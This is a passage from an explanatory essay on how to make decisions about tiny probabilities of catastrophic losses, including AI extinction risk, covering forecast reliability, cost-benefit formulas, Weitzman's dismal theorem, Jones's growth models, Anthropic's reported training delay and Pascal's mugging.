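| 0.5% to 2% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% to 10% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 0.01% to 100% | 1% | 10.9% |

The mean depends mostly on the top of the range. If she lowers the bottom end from 0.1% to 0.001% and leaves the top at 10%, the middle falls tenfold, to 0.1%, but the mean only halves, to 1.1%. A skeptic who says "almost certainly negligible, but perhaps 10%" may therefore have conceded a higher probability than it seems. This applies to one person's doubts about one event, and averaging several people's answers raises further problems.

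The calculation can also produce nonsense. In *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, a journalist asks a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation that somebody will shut down. He has no idea. When pressed for numbers, he spreads his belief evenly over every power of ten from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1. His middle value is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the mean is 1 in 230, which becomes the headline.

A commenter traced the problem to the cosmologist's spread, which is far from neutral. It gives a 1% chance that the danger exceeds 10%, and he had no evidence for that. The mean would have been 1 in 2,300 if he had started at 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ instead, and 50% if he had spread his belief evenly on an ordinary scale from 0% to 100%. Anyone who converts "I don't know" into a probability has to choose the number. The 2.1% has the same weakness, and it is worth taking seriously only if the forecaster has reasons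 for both her 10% and her even spread.

### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on any of the published probabilities of extinction from AI. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise and think companies may find them useful. But they argue that, to be legitimate, a government that limits people's freedom must give them reasons and should not act on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it has to explain why, and citing a 3% forecast does not do that.

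Narayanan and Kapoor look for past cases that could justify a probability estimate and find no suitable reference class. People have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. None of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which are the main unknowns. They concede that uniqueness is a matter of degree, since every choice of reference class involves judgment.

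Theory doesn't fill the gap either. Asteroid forecasts work because physics connects small impacts to large ones. For AI, some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level machines would need by comparing them with the brain. The assumptions behind those estimates are much shakier, and they concern only when the machines might arrive, not whether people could control them. The probabilities therefore rest on judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call them "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite XPT, where even the middle half of AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

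A good forecasting record may not be enough reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk, because skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to extinction and ordinary scores hardly penalize forecasters who exaggerate rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that if the true chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the Brier score would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better.

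That figure is so large partly because their two forecasters answer different questions, so differences in luck outweigh the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, around 100,000 would be enough. A direct test needs even fewer. If a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and none happens, the rule of three makes a true rate of 1% hard to believe. Organizers could use this test to identify people who habitually exaggerate rare risks. The more serious doubt, whether skill carries over to AI, remains.

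Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about extinction may be drawn to forecasting. Scoring may also push estimates up, because the logarithmic score, a common alternative to Brier's, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% to something that then happens. They also note that scoring rewards an unsure forecaster for reporting the mean of her range, whereas "true belief" might better describe the median. The forecaster above has a mean of 2.1% and a median of 1%. But a policymaker weighing expected losses needs the mean, which is the number that scoring rewards.

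#### The replies

The blogger Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues that people can sensibly give probabilities to one-off events, and that a probability doesn't have to show how much evidence supports it. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both get 50% for heads, and anyone who wants to know how much the speaker knows can ask. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree, so this defense of the forecasts doesn't answer their objection. They argue that when someone does ask about extinction from AI, the evidence offered is too weak to justify a law.

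Hickman (2024), then a product manager at Metaculus, replied to them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* a few weeks after the essay appeared. She pointed out that calling a risk "negligible", as they do, is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. Numbers make it easier to see where people disagree. In her example, a skeptic puts extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the U.S. power grid for a day. When such an attack happens, the skeptic raises the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. A more worried person, who had expected the attack, moves only from 10% to 10.2%.

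The skeptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack times a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction after it is already 1 in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's original estimate. But the error supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found it if the skeptic had only said "negligible".

Her other example is less effective. Metaculus users gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% by February 11, 2022, while some newspapers were still saying it would not happen. Russia invaded on February 24. This supports the case for forecasting wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasters have shown skill in geopolitics.

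Grace's point that policy already rests on guesses is harder to rebut. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes the same point using the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned of the danger, though like AI forecasters they had no large statistical trials to draw on. Risk management normally relies on contested, imprecise probabilities based on expert judgment, and choosing to wait also carries risks.

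Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a guess. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. A reader commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that good policies should also work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor defend their position by arguing that those who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a respectable political principle, but following it leads to bad results if the danger is real and proof comes too late.

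Grace's argument shows that decisions need estimates, but it doesn't show that surveys supply good ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that only report researchers' combined numbers. Grace sees a more modest use for them. However unreliable their exact figures are, they disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She thinks such rough estimates should usually lead to urgent, more careful analysis of the problem rather than action based on the numbers themselves.

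By 2026 some of the disagreement had shifted from whether the numbers are right to what planners should do with them. In a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Defense planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues also recommend setting triggers in advance that would require agencies to revise plans that assume slow progress. One example is AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own.

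Even when a probability is reliable, a government also needs to know whether a particular action would change it. Sarma and colleagues point out that a decisionmaker can learn little about this from a 20% chance of an event. Another of the essay's commenters raised a similar problem about extinction. The risk from an asteroid might be close to zero because people would deflect it, and it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection program because the risk is so low. With AI, a forecaster who says 1% may be assuming that companies and governments will work hard on safety, so the forecast would no longer apply if they took it as a reason to do less.

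## When the size of the loss outweighs its likelihood

A government can have good reason to pay for protection against a disaster that will probably never happen. Suppose a measure costs C and lowers the probability of a loss L by Δp. On average it prevents Δp × L of damage, so it is worth its cost if

Δp × L > C, or equivalently Δp > C/L

Spending $10 billion to make a $100 trillion loss less likely breaks even if it lowers the probability by 0.01 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.99%, because the cost is 0.01% of the loss. A loss of $100 trillion is roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

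### The probability as a ceiling

This formula does not include the probability of the disaster, so lowering that probability from 10% to 9.99% is worth as much as lowering it from 0.02% to 0.01%. The probability still matters because it limits how much risk a measure can remove, and therefore how much anyone should pay for it. The table shows this spending limit for three estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. For simplicity, it keeps the loss at $100 trillion, though most people would value humanity's survival far more highly.

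| Estimate | Most that removing the whole risk is worth | Share of the risk a $10 billion program must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (AI experts in XPT) | $3 trillion | 0.33% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters in XPT) | $380 billion | 2.6% |
| 1 in 30 million (graduates answering in odds) | $3.3 million | more than all of it |

The AI experts and the superforecasters gave different estimates of the risk, but both could support a $10 billion program that they expected to remove a thirtieth of it. They would have more reason to argue about whether the program would achieve that reduction than about the size of the risk.

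The effect of a measure can also be uncertain. A program with a 1 in 100 chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth as much as one that is sure to lower it by 0.01 points. Nobody could confirm afterwards that either had worked, since a world with a 1% risk looks just like a world with a 0.99% risk. A badly designed measure might raise the risk, and a larger L would then make it a worse idea.

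### Insurance, asteroids and Posner's "Catastrophe"

Home insurance seems to fail the test. Suppose a family has $500,000, of which $400,000 is its house, and the house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year. The expected loss is $400 a year, and an insurer has to charge more than that to stay in business. Paying $600 can still make sense, because money matters more to people who have little left. A common way to model this is to assume that every halving of wealth hurts equally. A fire would leave the family with a fifth of its wealth, so on this assumption full insurance is worth up to

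$500,000 × (1 − 0.2^0.001) ≈ $804 a year

L should therefore measure how much a loss would hurt, which can be well above its price.

Asteroid detection fits the formula more directly. An asteroid at least a kilometer across hits the Earth roughly once every 500,000 years. If an impact would do $100 trillion of damage, the expected loss is $200 million a year, and a search that costs $40 million a year pays for itself if it removes a fifth of the risk. The search reduces that loss only if people can deflect an asteroid it finds or prepare for the impact. Astronomers have now found nearly all the asteroids of this size and know of none that threatens the Earth in the next century, so further searching would reduce the risk very little, however bad an impact would be.

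The American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to such dangers in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He defined a catastrophe as an event that people believe is very unlikely but that would do harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with what came before. When the probability is unknown, Posner suggested, one can work backwards from the budget. If a government spends $10 million a year to prevent a $100 trillion disaster, dividing the spending by the loss gives 1 in 10 million, roughly the yearly probability that would justify the spending. A reader who thinks the probability is higher has a reason to ask for more money.

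The method assumes that the spending would remove the whole risk. A small budget can also mean that officials take the danger seriously but think more money would achieve little.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In all these examples, the size of the loss is known. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) asked what happens when nobody can say how large the loss could be. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, he combined 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, then allowed for the gases that warming would release from frozen soils. He estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "wildly uncertain".

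His argument turns on the tail of a probability distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, such as that of the bell curve, probabilities shrink at least exponentially as outcomes get worse. In a fat tail they shrink more slowly. Suppose the chance of losing more than x trillion dollars is 1/x in one case and 1/x² in another, for any x above 1. The expected loss is the sum of what each range of losses contributes:

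| Size of the loss | Contribution if the chance is 1/x | Contribution if the chance is 1/x² |
|---|---|---|
| $1–10 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| $10–100 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $0.18 trillion |
| $100–1,000 trillion | $2.3 trillion | $0.018 trillion |
| All losses | no finite total | $2 trillion |

If the probability of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to 1/x, each tenfold increase in x adds the same amount to the expected loss, which therefore grows without limit. If the probability falls in proportion to 1/x², the expected loss is finite, although Weitzman would call both tails fat.

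Weitzman argues that tails are naturally fat for disasters outside our experience, because we have to estimate how variable the world is from limited data. If a quantity follows a bell curve with a known average and spread, the chance of a value six standard deviations above the average is about one in a billion. If the average and spread have to be estimated from ten measurements, the chance of a value that far out should be put at about 1 in 7,000. More data would thin the tail, but we can't collect data on many planet-wide disasters.

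A society can't lose more than everything it has, so a fat tail alone doesn't make the loss infinite. The last step is to count harm the way the insured family does. Suppose that when consumption falls to a tenth, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much, and when it falls to a hundredth, 10,000 times as much. Suppose also that the first fall has a 1 in 10 chance, the second a 1 in 100 chance, and so on. The expected value of an extra dollar in the future is then at least

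(1/10 × 100) + (1/100 × 10,000) + (1/1,000 × 1,000,000) + … = 10 + 100 + 1,000 + …

This sum has no limit. Taken literally, this means people today should give up almost everything they have to guarantee the future a little more. This result is known as the dismal theorem. When the tail is fat enough and people dislike risk enough, the standard calculation stops giving a usable answer.

Weitzman made the answer finite by putting a large but limited value on avoiding the end of civilization, much as governments put a value on avoiding a death, so he did not recommend giving up everything. The answer then depends on that value. In the example, ignoring any fall in consumption worse than 90% gives a total of 10, ignoring only falls worse than 99% gives 110, and ignoring only falls worse than 99.9% gives 1,110. With a thin tail, the choice of cutoff would hardly matter. Weitzman concluded that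 climate policy should resemble buying insurance against a catastrophe.

The economist William Nordhaus, who built some of the best-known models of climate costs and benefits, replied that the theorem holds "under certain circumstances", namely when fat tails are combined with strong risk aversion. The example shows why both matter. If a tenfold fall in consumption made an extra dollar worth only about three times as much, the same probabilities would give a total of about 0.46.

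Daily life also suggests that people don't treat ruin as infinitely bad. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* objects that anyone who applied Weitzman's reasoning to their own life would never get out of bed, for fear of slipping in the shower. This is a good argument against assigning ruin an infinite value, but Weitzman had already replaced that value with a finite one. The article also objects that people would notice rapid warming and change course. That helps only if the damage is slow enough to stop once it becomes visible.

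In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman argued that it would be implausible for unlikely but very harmful events to have little influence on the economics of climate change. He added that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. The modest version of his argument still holds after Nordhaus's reply. Where the tail is fat, an analyst who leaves out the worst cases has to justify doing so.

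### Rules for choosing without a single probability

Weitzman still used probabilities, however rough. Other decision rules need only a range of probabilities, or none at all. The hypothetical example below compares these rules for a government choosing among four policies for a dangerous technology. The forecaster described earlier puts the risk between 0.1% and 10%, with a mean of about 2%. The payoffs are invented and are in trillions of dollars, compared with stopping the technology altogether.

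| Policy | If the danger is real | If it isn't | Expected value at 2% | Expected value at 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −100 | 50 | **47.0** | 35.0 | 100 |
| Light safeguards | −60 | 47 | 44.9 | **36.3** | 60 |
| Heavy safeguards | −20 | 35 | 33.9 | 29.5 | **20** |
| Stop | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Ordinary expected value, using the mean of 2%, favors proceeding. Each of the other rules picks a different policy.

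Maximin is the rule of picking the policy with the best worst case, regardless of probabilities. Here that policy is stopping, and it would still be stopping if the possible gain were $5,000 trillion and the chance of disaster one in a billion. The rule makes sense against an opponent who will do whatever hurts most, but an unknown risk involves no such opponent.

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a less extreme rule, maxmin expected utility. The decisionmaker works out each policy's expected value at every probability in the range, then chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. All three policies that allow the technology do worst at 10%, where light safeguards have the highest expected value. The rule also explains the common choices in Ellsberg's urn, since each favored bet has the higher minimum chance of winning.

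The weakness of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is that somebody has to set the range. Proceeding beats light safeguards whenever the top of the range is below about 7%, so two officials who agree on every payoff could reach different decisions because one sets the top at 5% and the other at 10%. The rule becomes maximin if the range runs from 0% to 100%, and ordinary expected value if it shrinks to a single number.

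Minimax regret measures how far each policy's result falls short of the best that any policy would have achieved in the same circumstances, and selects the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Stopping has a regret of 50 if the danger isn't real, and proceeding has a regret of 100 if it is. The rule selects heavy safeguards, which have a maximum regret of 20. Unlike maximin, it gives missed gains the same weight as losses.

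But regret depends on which options are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a reckless fifth policy that would lose 300 if the danger is real and gain 100 if it isn't. No one using this rule would choose it, but it raises the maximum regret of heavy safeguards to 65, because choosing them would mean missing a larger gain if the danger isn't real. Light safeguards, with a maximum regret of 60, become the recommended policy. It is hard to see why an option that everybody rejects should change the choice among the others.

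#### The precautionary principle

Environmental law often relies on the precautionary principle. Governments agreed to a weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. It doesn't specify how strict those measures should be. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

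The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because precautions carry risks too. Keeping a new drug off the market protects some patients from side effects, but others may die waiting for it. If the principle forbids every action that might do serious harm, it forbids both approving the drug and delaying it. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives an answer because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

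In the table, the strong version seems to require stopping. But the $50 trillion given up by stopping could include cures for diseases. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a personal example in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that argues for slowing AI development. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Stopping could lead to similar deaths by delaying cures, so it also needs to be justified.

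Sunstein still supports guarding against the worst catastrophes when nobody can assign probabilities to them, provided that governments also consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create. This approach is more useful than the strong precautionary principle, but it requires the comparison of costs and benefits that the strong principle seemed to make unnecessary.

### Jones on growth and extinction

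The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but also brings a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. He says he made up the levels of risk.

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, six times average yearly consumption. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10%. If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss of life is worth 6% of consumption (1% × 6), which is less than the gain, so continuing is worthwhile. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, which is more than the gain, and society should stop at once.

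At a risk of 1%, society should still stop eventually, because a year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer. How soon depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2.

| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction accepted |
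|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction therefore depends on a technical assumption about how much people enjoy being very rich. Economists commonly set γ to 1 or more, and Jones himself finds the consequences of setting it to 1 unappealing.

In his other model, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. Jones calculated the highest risk at which adopting AI would still be better than never adopting it:

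| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and a halved death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume. That is why even infinite wealth justifies little more risk than 10% growth. Longer lives justify much more risk, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does. With γ at 3 and no change in death rates, the highest acceptable risk is 1.9%. This falls between the XPT superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, so the two groups would make opposite choices.

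Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if death rates stay the same, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. The 91% figure depends heavily on the discount rate. Jones chose one that makes the distant future count almost as much as the present if AI succeeds, which makes the value of success enormous.

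Jones acknowledges that his models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse. A more serious limitation is that the models only let society adopt AI now or reject it forever. If ten years of safety work could halve the risk, waiting might be better than either option, and Jones notes that his cutoffs apply only once the risk can't be lowered further.

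#### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given and asks what society should pay to make it safer. His main example, in the draft of March 2025, rests on these assumptions:

- Without any spending, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction ten years from now.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
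- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, and future generations count for nothing.

Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with other values for the main assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was very low or hard to reduce. When he counted future generations equal in number to the people alive today, the average rose to 18.4%.

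These figures look too high on Jones's own assumptions. He puts U.S. GDP at about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. Lowering each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points is worth 0.33% × $10 million, or about $33,000, so the program would cost about four times what it is worth. The cause seems to be that the equations measure spending as a share of ten years' income, but the value of life as a multiple of one year's consumption. The simulations use the same equations, so their averages are probably too high as well.

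The break-even formula gives a simpler test. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 per person. Dividing that by $10 million shows that the spending must lower the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points to break even. On Jones's main assumptions, it would lower the risk by only about 0.034 points, so it fails. If the starting risk were 3% instead of 1%, the spending would lower it by about 0.1 points and pass. A cheaper way of reducing the risk could pass even at 1%.

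Jones's broader argument doesn't depend on the equations. U.S. agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, even to people who care only about those now alive. He also compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%, although he admits there is little sense that this was the right amount. The comparison shows that people will pay a lot to avoid a small risk of death, but not that spending would reduce the risk from AI by a similar amount.

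### RAND on asymmetric costs

Many people argue for preparing early for human-level AI because doing too little could cause much more harm than doing too much. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues consider both mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators may respond chaotically. If governments prepare now and it doesn't arrive until 2050, they will have paid early for technical staff and ways to test AI systems and track their progress, all of which would be useful anyway.

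The harms of precaution are easier to overlook because they are spread out and often invisible. Money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present problems. Badly designed rules may favor large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers, and restrict AI tools that people use for defense. They may also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. Sarma and colleagues warn that the asymmetry argument can justify "almost any level of precautionary spending", since supporters of each new measure can point to a possible catastrophe.

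Applying the formula to all the measures together offers some protection against this. Suppose the total risk is 0.38%, and the supporters of 100 programs each promise to lower it by 0.01 percentage points. Judged alone, each program might pass at a cost of $10 billion, but the promised reductions add up to a full percentage point, more than twice the total risk. Most of the promises must be false or count the same reduction more than once. Even when L is large, supporters still have to explain where their share of the reduction comes from.

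Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that would help whenever transformative AI arrives, such as building the ability to test it. They would tie other policies to explicit assumptions about timing. Strict near-term safety requirements, for example, make most sense if transformative AI is close. With this approach, fewer policies depend on guessing the date correctly, but governments still have to decide how much to spend even on the measures that help regardless of timing.

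### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced a precaution of this kind. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to the essay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purposes were to improve the model's alignment and to prevent the theft of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend it if necessary.

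In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that developers and governments can change the size of the risk, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. His emphasis, like the formula's, is on Δp, but his argument leaves open how much this particular delay changed the risk.

The AI Futures Project estimated one part of the effect, the delay in dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports that the group's model gives a median delay of only two to three days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. The delay is a few days rather than six weeks because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

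A waiting period before new models can help with AI research would cause a longer delay. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that if the company kept the wait in place while AI progress accelerated, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

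Whether a few days' delay is worth its cost depends on how much it lowers the risk. Suppose the training delay lasts two and a half days and costs $5 billion, counting lost income and postponed benefits to users, and the loss at stake is again $100 trillion. The delay then has to lower the risk by at least 0.005 percentage points to justify its cost. If postponing dangerous AI by a year would lower the risk by two points, and every day helped equally, two and a half days would lower it by about 0.014 points, which is more than enough. If a year would lower the risk by only half a point, two and a half days would lower it by about 0.003 points, and the extra time alone would not justify the cost. Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China, but neither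 view includes an estimate of how much a single day would help.

The extra time may also be the less important benefit, because Anthropic's stated aim was to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to alignment projects. To judge the delay by the formula, an outsider would need to know how likely someone was to steal the weights before and after the security work, how much the alignment work lowered the chance that the model would behave dangerously, and how much harm would follow in each case. Tests of the company's defenses could help estimate the chance of theft, but nobody has a comparable test for alignment.

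Competition could reduce the benefit or reverse it. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading U.S. companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a less careful company used the time to move ahead, the overall risk might rise even though Anthropic's model became safer. But if rivals felt pressure to match the delay, the benefit would be larger than Anthropic could achieve alone.

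What Anthropic would have done otherwise also matters. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic would have given up little by delaying, and the delay would have achieved little apart from whatever the reassigned staff accomplished. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing its original training schedule and how it used its computers during the six weeks.

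## Whether tiny probabilities of enormous losses should decide what we do

The break-even formula sets no upper limit on the loss, so if the loss is large enough, any measure that lowers its probability even slightly passes the break-even test, however far-fetched the danger. Philosophers have argued about this problem since the seventeenth century. Most of their examples involve an enormous gain, but an enormous loss raises the same problem.

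### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that everyone should bet on God's existence. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, quotes his reasoning: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs anything a person could give up. The usual objection is that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. Each offers an infinite reward, so the calculation gives no reason to bet on one over another.

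*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) replaces the infinite stakes with enormous finite ones. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and it is negligible compared with 3^^^^3.

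Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that judges how likely a claim is by how simple it is, halving the probability for each extra binary digit needed to describe it. A few more digits can describe a vastly larger number of victims, so the threatened harm grows much faster than its probability shrinks. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no solution.

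Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with numbers that are easier to follow. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger will keep his promise is 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. On average that is worth 100 days, 99 more than Pascal would give up, so he hands over the wallet. If Pascal had been a thousand times more skeptical, the mugger could have promised a thousand times as much.

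One reply is that we should think a promise less likely the more it offers. If Pascal gives 10 quadrillion days a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion, and 1,000 quadrillion days a probability of 1 in 1,000 quadrillion, both offers have an expected value of one day, and the mugger gains nothing by promising more. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that such a rule, now called the leverage penalty, is justified because very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others. But Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* also reports Yudkowsky's criticism that someone who starts with a probability of one in 3^^^^3 could never see enough evidence to change their mind, even if the stranger had real powers and displayed them.

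A commenter under Yudkowsky's post argued that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. When so many lives are at stake, even a tiny difference between the two probabilities is enough to determine whether to pay.

### Fifty thousand small trades

Philosophers call the view behind these gambles fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it roughly as the claim that, for any guaranteed good and any probability above zero, there is some finite good so large that having that probability of getting it is better. Applied to losses, it means that for any certain harm, a tiny chance of a sufficiently terrible disaster is worse. Maximizing expected value leads to both conclusions if there is no limit to how good or bad things can get. A fanatic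 can still refuse to pay the mugger, but only if the probability that the mugger will deliver is too low for the size of the promise.

Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten in exchange for reducing the probability of getting them by 0.1%. He makes this offer 50,000 times in a row.

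| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Every trade looks like a bargain, but someone who accepts them all has exchanged a certain year for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory for ranking gambles must do one of three things:

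- Accept the last ticket as better than the first. They call this recklessness, and it is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Refuse a trade somewhere along the way. They call this timidity. At some point, a slight fall in the probability outweighs any increase in the reward, however large.
- Say that each ticket is better than the one before it but that the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

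The exact figures don't matter, because the devil could offer smaller cuts or larger multiples. Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity and focus on the other two options.

Their best argument against timidity starts with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the raffle is changed so that 99% of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save only 999. That seems clearly better. Each further round of changes multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 rounds in all, the smaller number is zero, and the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. A timid theory may imply that this is no better than the original raffle, because the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. If so, it must deny that every round made the raffle better.

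### Wilkinson's defense of fanaticism

Wilkinson starts from a choice between two charities. A $2,000 gift can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Expected value favors the research even if that chance is 1 in 10^100. Most people find this absurd, but Wilkinson distrusts the reaction because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

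He argues that the alternatives are stranger. Suppose Maria would not give up 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number, but would give up one certain life for a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion. If the numbers of lives in the second choice are multiplied by 1,000, she must choose between 1,000 certain lives and a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 trillion, and she takes the certain lives. Her ranking has reversed although the two choices have the same structure. She could avoid this by refusing to give up even one certain life, or any smaller certain good. But then there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no benefit at the lower one, however vast, is better than even the most trivial benefit at the higher one.

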